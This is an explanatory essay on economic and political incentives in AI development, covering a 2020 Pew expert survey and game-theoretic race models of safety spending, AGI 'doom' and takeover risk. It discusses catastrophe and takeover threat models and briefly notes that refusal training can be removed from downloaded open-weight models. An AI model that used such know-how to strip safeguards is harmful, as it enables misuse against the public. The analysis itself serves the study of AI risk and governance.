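# Political and economic incentives in AI development, and whether safety work keeps pace with capability work

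## The question, and what would answer it

Companies sell AI and governments draw power from it, so both have reasons to build it quickly. Many of them also try to keep it from doing harm by publishing ethical principles, hiring safety researchers and promising tests before release. People disagree about whether these efforts change how fast AI develops or what its users do with it, partly because they treat those two questions as one.

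Capability work is the research, engineering and computing power that goes into making AI systems able to do more. For example, a company might train a larger model on more data so that the model can write longer programs. Safety work is research, testing and safeguards meant to stop AI systems causing harm through misuse, error or loss of control. A safety team might spend a month trying to get a new model to explain how to culture a pathogen, then build a filter to block the kinds of answers it gave.

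A good deal of work improves both safety and capability. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. If given a question, it may reply with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then train it on examples of requests and good answers until it does what the user asks. This makes the model safer, since it will also follow a standing instruction never to give out private addresses. It also makes the model far easier to sell, and more useful to someone who wants help with a fraud. Safety work therefore appears to be doing well only if this training is counted as safety work rather than capability work.

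### The parallel claim

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs a developer $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm on average, of which $5 million would have fallen on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. Running the test leaves society as a whole $90 million better off but the developer $5 million worse off. A developer that considers only its own finances will run a test when it costs less than the harm the developer itself would avoid. It will skip tests that cost more than that, even when they cost less than the total harm they would prevent.

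Some safety work is also what economists call a public good. Once a researcher publishes a method for detecting deceptive outputs from a model, every developer can use it at the same time, and nobody can keep a rival from doing so. Economists expect private buyers to fund too little of such work, since each does better by waiting for another to pay. Capability work has spillovers too (users often get more from a good model than they pay for it), but the model's owner can charge for access.

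Taking competition into account as well leads to a pessimistic view that many people hold in some form. This view, here called the parallel claim, is that safety and ethics efforts run alongside hasty or harmful AI development without slowing it. Its premises are roughly these.

1. The rewards for greater capability are large, and most of them go to whoever builds it. *(Pace)*
2. Safety work costs time, money and computing power, and much of its benefit goes to others. *(Pace)*
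3. Rivals do not wait while one developer tests. *(Pace)*
4. Governments want a lead over other governments, so they hesitate to slow their own companies, and some of them are customers for the harmful uses. *(Pace and harmful uses)*
5. A well-behaved system does not remove a badly behaved one. *(Harmful uses)*

The premises marked "pace" bear on whether safety work keeps up with capability work. Those marked "harmful uses" bear on whether ethical AI reduces harmful uses or only coexists with them. The two questions can have different answers. Even if safety work kept pace at the five best laboratories, an interior ministry could still buy face-recognition software for harmful uses from a sixth firm.

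Neither conclusion follows from the premises alone. Premises 1 to 3 give a reason to think that each developer spends less on safety than would be best for everyone. But a developer can spend too little every year and still spend enough to stop things getting worse. Showing that safety work is falling behind also requires an account of how the shortfall grows. Race models, which treat AI development as a contest with a large extra reward for arriving first, are meant to provide one. Premise 5 is close to a truism and proves little without substitution, where one supplier refuses a use and another supplies it instead. Where no other supplier exists, a refusal does remove the harmful use.

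### What experts expected in 2020

*Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Pew Research Center, 2021) is an early statement of a parallel claim about AI ethics. In June and July 2020, Pew and Elon University emailed more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public. The main question was whether, by 2030, most AI systems in use would "employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good". Of the 602 people who answered, 68% said no and 32% said yes.

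Those percentages measure the opinions of the people who responded, not the probability of any outcome. The sample was not random, since people chose whether to take part and invitees could pass the link on. Of those who gave details about themselves, about 77% lived in North America. Pew Research Center warns against projecting the figures to any other group. The responses were also collected more than two years before ChatGPT, and most respondents had face recognition, credit scoring or targeted advertising in mind. Only a few worried about machines escaping human control.

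Even the yes and no voters disagreed less than their votes suggest. Elon University's *Credited Responses*, which sorts the signed answers by vote, notes that most yes voters also voiced doubts. James Morris of Carnegie Mellon University voted yes but called his hope a long shot. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman voted no, though he thought that efforts to limit malicious actors "should eventually succeed".

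The written answers are more useful than the vote, and several state the parallel claim outright. Chris Arkenberg, a research manager at Deloitte, told Pew Research Center that ethical AI would appear wherever regulation, markets, recruitment and public expectation demanded it, and that innumerable weaponized and exploitative systems would appear at the same time. Stephan Humer, who studies the sociology of the internet in Berlin, expected ethics to play a major role in official systems and none in the tools that criminals rent to one another. The lawyer Greg Shatan expected ethical use to be widespread and questionable use to occur "where an ethicist would least want it to be", in policing and oppressive states. Pamela McCorduck, a writer on the history of AI, thought that principles would come to govern most applications but that unethical AI would persist, sometimes unnoticed until it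 had done serious damage.

All four are talking about harmful uses. None predicts that safety work will lag, and Humer and McCorduck rather expect the ethical side to do well. The argument about pace comes from other respondents. Chris Savage, an expert on regulation in Washington, stated premise 2 when he reasoned that working out what a public-spirited algorithm looks like would take developers time and money "with no evident return on that expenditure", so they would skip it or skimp on it. Brad Templeton, a former chair of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Pew Research Center that giving up AI development only means that one's rivals build it, which is premise 3.

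Alexandra Samuel, a technology writer, expected an almost inevitable race to the bottom unless governments reached enforceable international agreements, because any government acting alone would fear handicapping its own companies. Her argument supports a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once. It also shows that a person can accept the first four premises and still think the outcome avoidable. David Karger, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted to address the externality directly. He called for laws to constrain what companies may do for profit, and for governments to put a price on public goods and pay for them, so that companies would have a profit motive to supply them.

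Premise 4 had so many supporters that Pew Research Center made it one of four main worries. The worry was that competition, especially between the United States and China, would matter more to the development of AI than any ethical issue. Charles Ess, a professor of media studies at the University of Oslo, lamented this motive and predicted that Silicon Valley companies would keep citing China to fend off outside regulation. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, in effect endorsed it, arguing that America and its allies should aim to lead in AI so that democratic values have a champion.

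Michael Wollowski, a computer scientist and one of the hopeful respondents, told Pew Research Center that Europe would insist on ethical systems, that its market was too big to lose, and that large companies would hardly bother to maintain a separate unethical version. Others hoped that AI itself would help people find unethical AI, or noted that societies had put safety mechanisms around nuclear technology. Erhardt Graeff, who studies technology and civic life, expected a generation of engineers who see ethics as part of the job, and employers who must behave well to hire them. But he made exceptions. He expected governments, corporations and powerful individuals to keep buying surveillance tools, careless people to build bad systems from cheap ready-made components, and a patchwork of national rules to undermine independent audits. These exceptions make his optimistic forecast hard to distinguish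 from the parallel claim about harmful uses.

### Markets, courts and the order of inventions

One objection to the parallel claim is that safety is not a net cost to the developer. On this view, unsafe products fail because customers leave or because courts and legislatures step in. Gregory Shannon, a software-security scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Pew Research Center that unethical systems can find only narrow use because people do not trust them, and that most of the world's demand will be for ethical ones. He thought the world might be halfway there by 2030. Tim Bray, a software engineer who has worked for Amazon and Google, expected unethical AI to cause enough pain that the law would make it unacceptable. A European business leader gave the example of a customer who, after an AI system rejects their insurance claim, can sue to find out why and force the insurer to show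 that it did not train the system on racially biased data.

The mechanism is sound in principle. In the invented example above, the developer would have an overwhelming reason to run the test, rather than a weak one, if a court made it pay for the full $100 million of harm. We would need company accounts and court records to find out how often caution is profitable in practice.

Still, the argument depends on whose money is at stake, because customers discipline a seller when they are the ones who get hurt. A firm that sells face recognition to a police force loses no sales among the people its software misidentifies. A research scientist at Google told Pew Research Center that large companies have incentives to do the right thing but that a small one can cheaply do otherwise, citing Clearview, which had scraped billions of facial images from the web in violation of the sites' terms of service.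 In Bray's account, too, regulation comes after the harm. That may be tolerable for a biased loan model, which a bank can withdraw, but not where the damage is permanent.

Donald Hicks of the University of Dallas made the economist's case for optimism, saying he knew of no technology that had lasted while broadly delivering unwanted or unfair outcomes. His example was American slavery, which he said faded as industry made it unprofitable. The example counts against his claim, because slavery lasted for more than two centuries and it took a civil war to end it.

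Another reply is that dangerous technologies will arrive, but people can still influence the order in which technologies are developed. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development: people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes Bostrom's passage and comments on it. Bostrom starts from a pessimism that believers in the parallel claim would recognize. Where a technology promises large profits and many independent powers can build it, someone will evade a ban, and for some technologies a single evasion is fatal. People can still affect the rate of development and perhaps the sequence. Vaccines and sensors, for instance, should come before engineered pathogens.

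Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, who developed the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators, distinguish ways one technology can lower the risk from another. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, while a defensive technology lowers the risk without changing it. A substitute delivers similar benefits with less danger, as low-emission energy does. The distinction matters for premise 5 because the protection people get depends on which kind of safety work they fund. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a safety technology, and it protects people only from models that have had that training and kept it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train the refusals out. Repairing the flaws in a hospital's software is defensive, and it helps just as much against an attacker's AI system as against one trained to refuse.

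Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has two complaints about Bostrom's passage. The first is that it gives up on bans too quickly. A lock is worth having even though it does not stop a determined burglar, and opposition to nuclear power seems to have prevented the exploration of some kinds of reactor technology by making them expensive to develop. Nielsen's point is that a technology's commercial potential is not fixed. If that is right, public opinion and law can shrink the rewards that premise 1 describes.

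The other complaint, that well-informed people cannot agree on what counts as defensive, is more damaging to the idea itself. Even a missile shield might tempt its owner to strike first. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth promoting, because it might help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would classify it that way now, though he finds it at least plausible that defence will require superintelligence.

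Sandbrink and colleagues concede that the principle works only where someone can foresee a technology's effects and alter its timing. They judge that both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. But someone must also want to alter the timing. Nielsen describes the underlying problem as aligning a liberal society, including its markets, with this kind of development, which implies that markets do not produce it on their own.

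### Counting effort and counting results

Two of the 2020 respondents saw the same flaw in the main question but drew opposite conclusions. Fernando Barrio, a lecturer in business law, told Pew Research Center that ethical codes might well be in place for most AI by 2030 but would not produce public good. Robert Atkinson, president of the foundation where Castro works, thought it didn't matter whether developers signed a code, because almost all AI applications already work as society expects. Both men distinguish input measures, which count effort such as papers, staff, money or signed principles, from outcome measures, which count results such as failures, incidents or safeguards that hold. The main question was about an input, whether systems would employ ethical principles, rather than whether anyone would be better off.

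Measures of effort and measures of results can disagree. Effort may not improve results if it goes into easy problems or into writing documents. Results can improve with no safety budget, as when a more capable model makes fewer mistakes. Growth in use can also outweigh real progress. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations, and good safety work brings this down to once in 10,000 while the number of conversations rises from one million to a hundred million. The model is ten times safer per conversation, but the number of dangerous answers rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Incident counts also rise when journalists start looking for incidents.

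An outcome measure based on the typical AI system will also miss the cases that matter most. Joshua Hatch, a journalist who covers technology, told Pew Research Center that he expected most AI to behave ethically but that this was "probably irrelevant", since a few bad applications at large scale could do the damage.

Input measures are still good evidence about incentives. If premises 1 and 2 are true, budgets and staff lists should show it years before any accident does. But they cannot show whether the effort was enough. "Keeping pace" might mean that safety work holds a steady share of a growing total, which a budget can show. It might also mean that safeguards stay adequate as models grow stronger, which only outcomes can show, and those come late. If each new generation is harder to control than the last, a steady share could leave the world less safe every year.

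Neither measure is enough to test the "without slowing it" part of the parallel claim, because that part is about cause. Safety papers and model capabilities could both climb for a decade, and the two curves would look the same whether safety work had delayed every release by six months or had delayed nothing. A test needs some idea of what would have happened otherwise, such as a release that a company held back while a rival went ahead, or an experiment in which people play the same game with and without a competitor. For harmful uses, the test is what the refused customer did next. If another supplier stepped in within a week, at the same price and quality, the refusal changed very little. If the replacement took two years and worked badly, the refusal delayed and weakened the harmful use, even though a simple count of harmful uses today would show no difference.

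## Theory: why competing developers spend too little on safety

Nobody can rerun the last few years of AI development with one company instead of several, but economists can model a simple race, work out how much safety each competitor would choose, and compare that with what a developer would choose without rivals. The results depend on the model's assumptions, and researchers who started with slightly different ones have disagreed about whether extra rivals make a race more dangerous and whether it helps for rivals to know more about one another.

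### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later papers still cite and extend. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

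A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival's win. At e = 0 the team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would lose its whole business to the winner has high enmity even if it feels no hostility toward its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, gives reasons why enmity might be lower. For example, the advantage of arriving first may be modest, or a disaster may threaten a wider economy that every firm depends on.

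Suppose that all capabilities are public, and that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by a lead Δ. The leader has chosen some safety level s₁. To overtake, the runner-up must make up the lead by taking fewer precautions, so it must cut its own safety to just below s₁ − Δ. Winning in that way is worth about s₁ − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the probability that its AI succeeds. Staying behind is worth s₁(1 − e), because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s₁ and the runner-up then gets 1 − e. So the runner-up will overtake if

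s₁ − Δ > s₁(1 − e), which simplifies to s₁ > Δ/e.

The leader would rather cut its safety than lose, so it lowers it to Δ/e, the level at which the runner-up has nothing to gain. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but that would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it, and staying behind is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The runner-up now gets nothing from the leader's success, so it gives up only if it could not get ahead even by abandoning all precautions.

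Both teams would do better if both were fully safe. With enmity at 0.5, the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and the runner-up would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But full safety is not stable, because the runner-up could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would give it almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader would then cut its own safety to get back ahead, and the cuts would continue until the leader's safety fell to 0.4. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, and it is the best equilibrium available. In a worse one, the leader expects the runner-up to take no precautions at all and has to drop to 0.2 to stay ahead. Suspicion of a rival can therefore raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 80% without any change in lead or enmity.

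A disaster in this model hurts the team that causes it as much as anyone else, so the shortfall in safety comes entirely from the contest between teams. With enmity at zero, every team chooses full safety. In the earlier example, the developer skipped the $10 million test because most of the harm would fall on other people. A real developer can face both problems at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats them separately, and finds that companies' safety incentives are weaker where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

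### Rivals, enmity and information

To compare races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because teams are usually too far apart in capability for skimping on safety to change the winner. When μ is close to zero, corner-cutting decides who wins, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. In every version of the model, danger falls as μ rises and as enmity falls.

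The effect of more rivals is easiest to see when no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that this was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the gain is (ε/μ) × s × e. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

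s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

A team with four rivals suffers the consequences of its own recklessness in only one case out of five, so it is more reckless than a team with one rival. When capabilities are public, more teams usually means a closer race and a less careful winner, because the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1).

An exception arises when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the risks, because they seldom win anyway and have little to lose by cutting safety. Adding teams makes each one more willing to take risks, but it also makes a strong, careful winner more likely. Which effect is larger depends on μ. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 78% to 86%. With μ at 6, the same change lowers it from about 2% to 0.5%.

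The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to three races and gives the chance of disaster in each.

| What the teams know | Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

All three races are safest when teams don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, which surprised the authors. A team that does not know where it stands has to choose one safety level for every case. In the first race most cases are not close, so a small cut in safety would rarely change the winner and would often spoil a victory the team would have had anyway. Once capabilities are public, two closely matched teams each know that a small cut would decide the race, so both cut. Teams that are far apart have less reason to cut,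 but in this race they were already fully safe without that knowledge. Sharing information can still help once teams know their own capabilities. In the last column, where enmity is low and skill brings little advantage, public capabilities are less dangerous than private ones.

This result assumes that the teams choose once and cannot react, which limits its use as an argument against inspections and disclosure rules. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and decide at every moment whether to stop for good. When the risk is high relative to the extra profit, each firm prefers to stop as long as the other does too. If a firm knows that its rival will see it stop and will then stop as well, it is willing to stop first, so perfect visibility limits how far the race can go. If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in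 which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

The effect of information about a rival depends on when a firm gets it and how the firm can respond. A team that learns its rival's strength before making its only choice knows how much safety it must give up to win. A firm that sees its rival slow down during the race can slow down in return. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where firms can pause and resume, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. But visibility can also discourage restraint. In some cases in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm suspects that its rival may never stop. Somewhat faster detection then prevents an early stop, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

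### Firms that divide a budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first. Safety spending lowers the risk of what the three economists call doom, but it delays AGI.

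As more firms enter, each one puts a larger share of its resources into speed, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a single firm has 1,000 researchers and assigns 500 of them to safety. If the same people were split among five firms of 200, and each firm assigned 50 to safety, the industry would have only 250 safety researchers. If the firms also kept their methods secret, only 50 of those 250 would have worked on the first AGI. With more firms competing, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be unsafe.

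Economists do not agree that adding competitors makes a race more dangerous in general. Polborn (2025) modelled players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. In that model, a second player creates the danger, but further players make everyone less reckless. The 2013 model also has an exception when capabilities are private. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) fits a model to a scenario of AI takeoff and finds that more labs make each lab race harder only if splitting the industry leaves its total hazard unchanged. The claim that a first rival increases the danger is therefore much better supported than the claim that six developers are more dangerous than three.

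The 2026 model also has a critical market size below which a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain. Above that size, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, meaning that the losses outweigh the gains when both are weighted by probability.

An invented example shows how joining the race can be rational. Suppose a firm values winning at +100 and doom at −100, and whoever builds AGI first causes doom with probability 60%. If the firm builds it first, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. If a rival does, the firm faces the same 60% chance of doom with no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −60. The firm would do best if nobody built AGI, which would give it a payoff of 0. But if it believes somebody will, winning raises its expected payoff by 40. Dziuda gave the same reasoning to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she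 and Bueno de Mesquita work, saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The doom term, −60, is the same whoever wins, so it cancels out of the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the cancellation effect and proposes making the firm that causes a disaster liable for it, so that part of the loss no longer cancels. In the example, a charge of 70 on the firm responsible for doom would lower the value of arriving first by 0.6 × 70 = 42. That is slightly more than the 40 to be gained, so the firm would rather lose. No court could collect after an extinction, so the firm would have to pay beforehand, perhaps through a compulsory insurance premium.

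Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that the model offers a new way to interpret company leaders' calls for regulation. A firm may want industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Dziuda's reasoning also accounts for executives who warn about AI while spending billions on it. But their behaviour is weak evidence for the model, because an executive who thought the risk negligible and liked the publicity might do the same. The reasoning depends on the firm's belief that the race will continue without it, so it does not apply to a firm that expects its own withdrawal to make its only serious rival relax.

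In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to end in doom when the number of firms is below the critical market size, and more likely when it is above. A possible explanation is that a firm with a valuable future has a reason to protect it, while a firm that races only because others are racing has little to protect and uses the extra resources to get ahead. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make doom more likely in a concentrated market. Dziuda suggested policies that hold down the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and capability work. That would strengthen a few very powerful companies, and how safe this would be depends on the disputed result about the number of competitors.

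In the model, firms also have a reason to commit to a slower and safer course. If one firm does so convincingly, its competitors slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. Suppose, for example, that the leader commits to full safety in the two-team example from 2013, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. The runner-up can now win at a safety level of just under 0.8, so it has no reason to go down to 0.2. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%, and the leader's payoff stays at about 0.4. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.45.

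The promise has to be binding because the leader would have a strong reason to break it. Once the runner-up has settled just under 0.8, the leader could win with a safety level only slightly below 1. High enmity also rules the promise out, since a leader with enmity of 1 gets nothing when its rival succeeds. Restraint by one firm looks less promising in Gan's racing model, where rivals slow only part of the way when one lab slows down and a common rule achieves much more.

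Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve matters in some environments, even though an additional competitor should on its own make the race worse. Because the project puts safety ahead of speed, it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful, much as a binding promise does. It would need to be fast enough to have some chance of reaching AGI first, or its precautions would protect nobody. It would also have to stay cautious under a government that wants to lead other governments, and the model does not guarantee that it would.

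### What the models assume

The models of 2013 and 2026 both have one winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how much that winner would gain. Supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. The paper replies that they may overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so racing may not be in a country's own interest. This is a good objection to advising countries to race, but a weaker objection to predicting that developers will race, because developers act on what they believe the prize to be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends assuming that the leading companies believe winning means deciding humanity's fate.

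Another objection, made in the forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, is that some models assume the biggest spender on capability always wins, when a developer that spends less might get lucky and finish first. In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory, which exaggerates the temptation to cut. Luck weakens that temptation but doesn't remove it, because even when teams know nothing about their capabilities and a small cut improves their odds only slightly, teams in a crowded race still choose too little safety.

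Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models has a single winner. The two firms earn profits at the same time, and each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also includes a safety threshold that rises at a constant rate, slower than the fastest possible rate of capability growth. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm is above the threshold. If both firms race, capability moves further ahead of safety every year, as the parallel claim about pace requires.

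Whether the firms race depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When it is high, a firm that is ahead stops and waits for safety to catch up, purely to protect its profits. Competition can therefore lead to restraint without government intervention, but only if firms believe the danger to themselves is large. Low risk does not guarantee a good outcome, because firms that race forever keep adding to the risk. The gap between capability and safety grows partly because the model assumes a fixed rate of safety progress, which firms cannot raise by spending more.

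Another shared premise is that developers must trade speed against safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) assume that each competitor splits its spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how it compares with its peers. But Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a lab also uses computing power to serve customers. It can divert some of that to safety without changing when it reaches new capabilities. Safety would still involve a trade-off, because customers would get less service and the lab would probably lose some revenue.

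Some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions, also helps sales. The 2013 model can include this effect by assuming that extra sales fund more research and so recover a fraction b of the speed lost to safety. A unit of safety then lowers the score by 1 − b instead of 1. By the same steps as before, the leader's safety becomes the smaller of 1 and Δ/(e(1 − b)). With a lead (Δ) of 0.2, an enmity (e) of 0.5 and half the lost speed recovered (b = 0.5), the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If sales recover all the lost speed, both teams choose full safety and there is no race to the bottom.

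The fraction b will differ between kinds of safety. Customers notice when a chatbot invents legal cases, and they may leave. They are much less likely to notice whether a developer has tested if its model could help someone make a biological weapon. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar distinction. It predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in safety against many types of accident but neglect research on rare catastrophes, and it cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A company could therefore spend heavily on safety and sell a more reliable product every year while doing too little about the disasters that race models are meant to describe.

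Sharing the prize increases safety because it has the same effect as reducing enmity. For the two teams with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2. If the winner must give a third of its gains to the loser, losing to a successful rival becomes worth half as much as winning. This is equivalent to an enmity of 0.5, so the leader's safety doubles to 0.4. With an equal split, neither team cares who wins and both choose full safety. A windfall clause, a promise by developers to give away much of any extreme profit, is a practical version of this idea, but its effect depends on who receives the money. If the third went to charity and the loser still got nothing, the leader's safety would stay at 0.2. Sharing also works only if the teams trust the winner to share, and a prize such as military superiority is hard to divide.

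The models also assume that a disaster ruins the competitors as well as everyone else. If half of the loss fell on people outside the race, each team would count only the other half, and the leader's safety in the first example would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh's result weakens in the same way, because firms in their model hold back only to protect their own future profits. The seller often bears almost none of the loss from harmful uses such as mistaken face recognition by the police, so even a high risk to the public gives it little reason to hold back.

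## Theory: how much of the speed comes from competition

Competition pushes AI developers to hurry, but a developer without rivals would hurry too, because an earlier release brings in revenue earlier. In November 2026, Gan, of Texas A&M University, estimated how much of the speed comes from competition by quantifying the different motives in a single economic model. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule held the same labs to the pace that was best for them as a group, the stretch would last 69 months and the probability would be about 6%.

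These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. Four of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal by a group of AI forecasters: the 18 months, the 75%, a 40% probability of AI takeover if outside assessors capped each company's risk, and the number of leading companies. The forecasters said they were highly uncertain and gave the numbers "for the sake of example". So the model is more useful for showing how the motives combine than for predicting dates or dangers.

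### How delay buys safety

In the model, each lab's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, a lab uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The dangerous period begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Better models help with the research, so progress accelerates during this period. At full speed, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

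Slowing down takes a surprisingly deep cut. Quadrupling the computing power devoted to research only doubles its pace, and a lab that holds back now will have far more computing power later. If x is the share that goes to capability research, the stretch lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

Halving the research share from 50% to 25% therefore adds only four months. To extend the period to 69 months, the labs have to cut research to 0.06% of their computing power, which is close to a halt.

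Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research at the 5% share multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36, so what a lab learns early protects it when its models are most dangerous. But delay also prolongs exposure to danger. Part of the danger comes from each step up in capability, when nobody yet knows how the new model will behave, and part comes from every month a powerful model runs. A slower lab knows more when it reaches each level, but it stays there longer. If safety research taught nothing, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not require it.

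Gan adds up the danger over the whole stretch into a cumulative hazard H, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.39. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers H. At racing speed it is 0.083, or 8.3%. This value shrinks as the labs slow down, because less danger is left to remove.

### Three reasons to hurry

The first reason is impatience. The labs discount future payoffs by 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year, so a payoff is worth slightly less if it arrives a month later.

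Others also bear part of the danger that each lab creates. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three, so each lab bears only a third of the loss that its haste imposes on the industry.

Finally, the labs compete for commercial leadership, a prize worth half of the industry's final value. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab that is a year ahead of both of its rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

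In a race among three labs, each lab gains 0.25% from arriving a month earlier because it is impatient and 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize improve, for a total of 2.75%. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it keeps speeding up until the safety value of a month's delay reaches three times that total, or 8.25%. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so nobody's odds change, and the group bears all the danger it creates. The rule therefore slows the labs until the safety value of a month's delay falls to 0.25%. For N labs, with a monthly discount rate r, a prize worth a share π of the industry's value and a contest sensitivity κ, this value is Nr + κ(N − 1)π when the labs race and r under the common rule.

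The table shows what happens when the motives operate in different combinations. The 37 months comes from the formula for T above.

| Motives at work | Value of a month where labs settle | Research share | Length of the stretch | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience, shared danger and contest (racing) | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Impatience and contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
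| Impatience and shared danger | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Impatience alone (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The probabilities under racing and the common rule are 69 percentage points apart. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the shared danger first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the last 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. Neither order is the right one, and the contest has no single share of its own, because the two motives multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything else, including the prize.

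A more serious reason for caution about the 91% is that the calculation assumes labs know the danger is great and race anyway. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put 50% of their computing power into research. Impatience and shared danger could account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.25%, so the contest had to account for the rest. A lab that thought the danger was small would need a much smaller prize to behave the same way.

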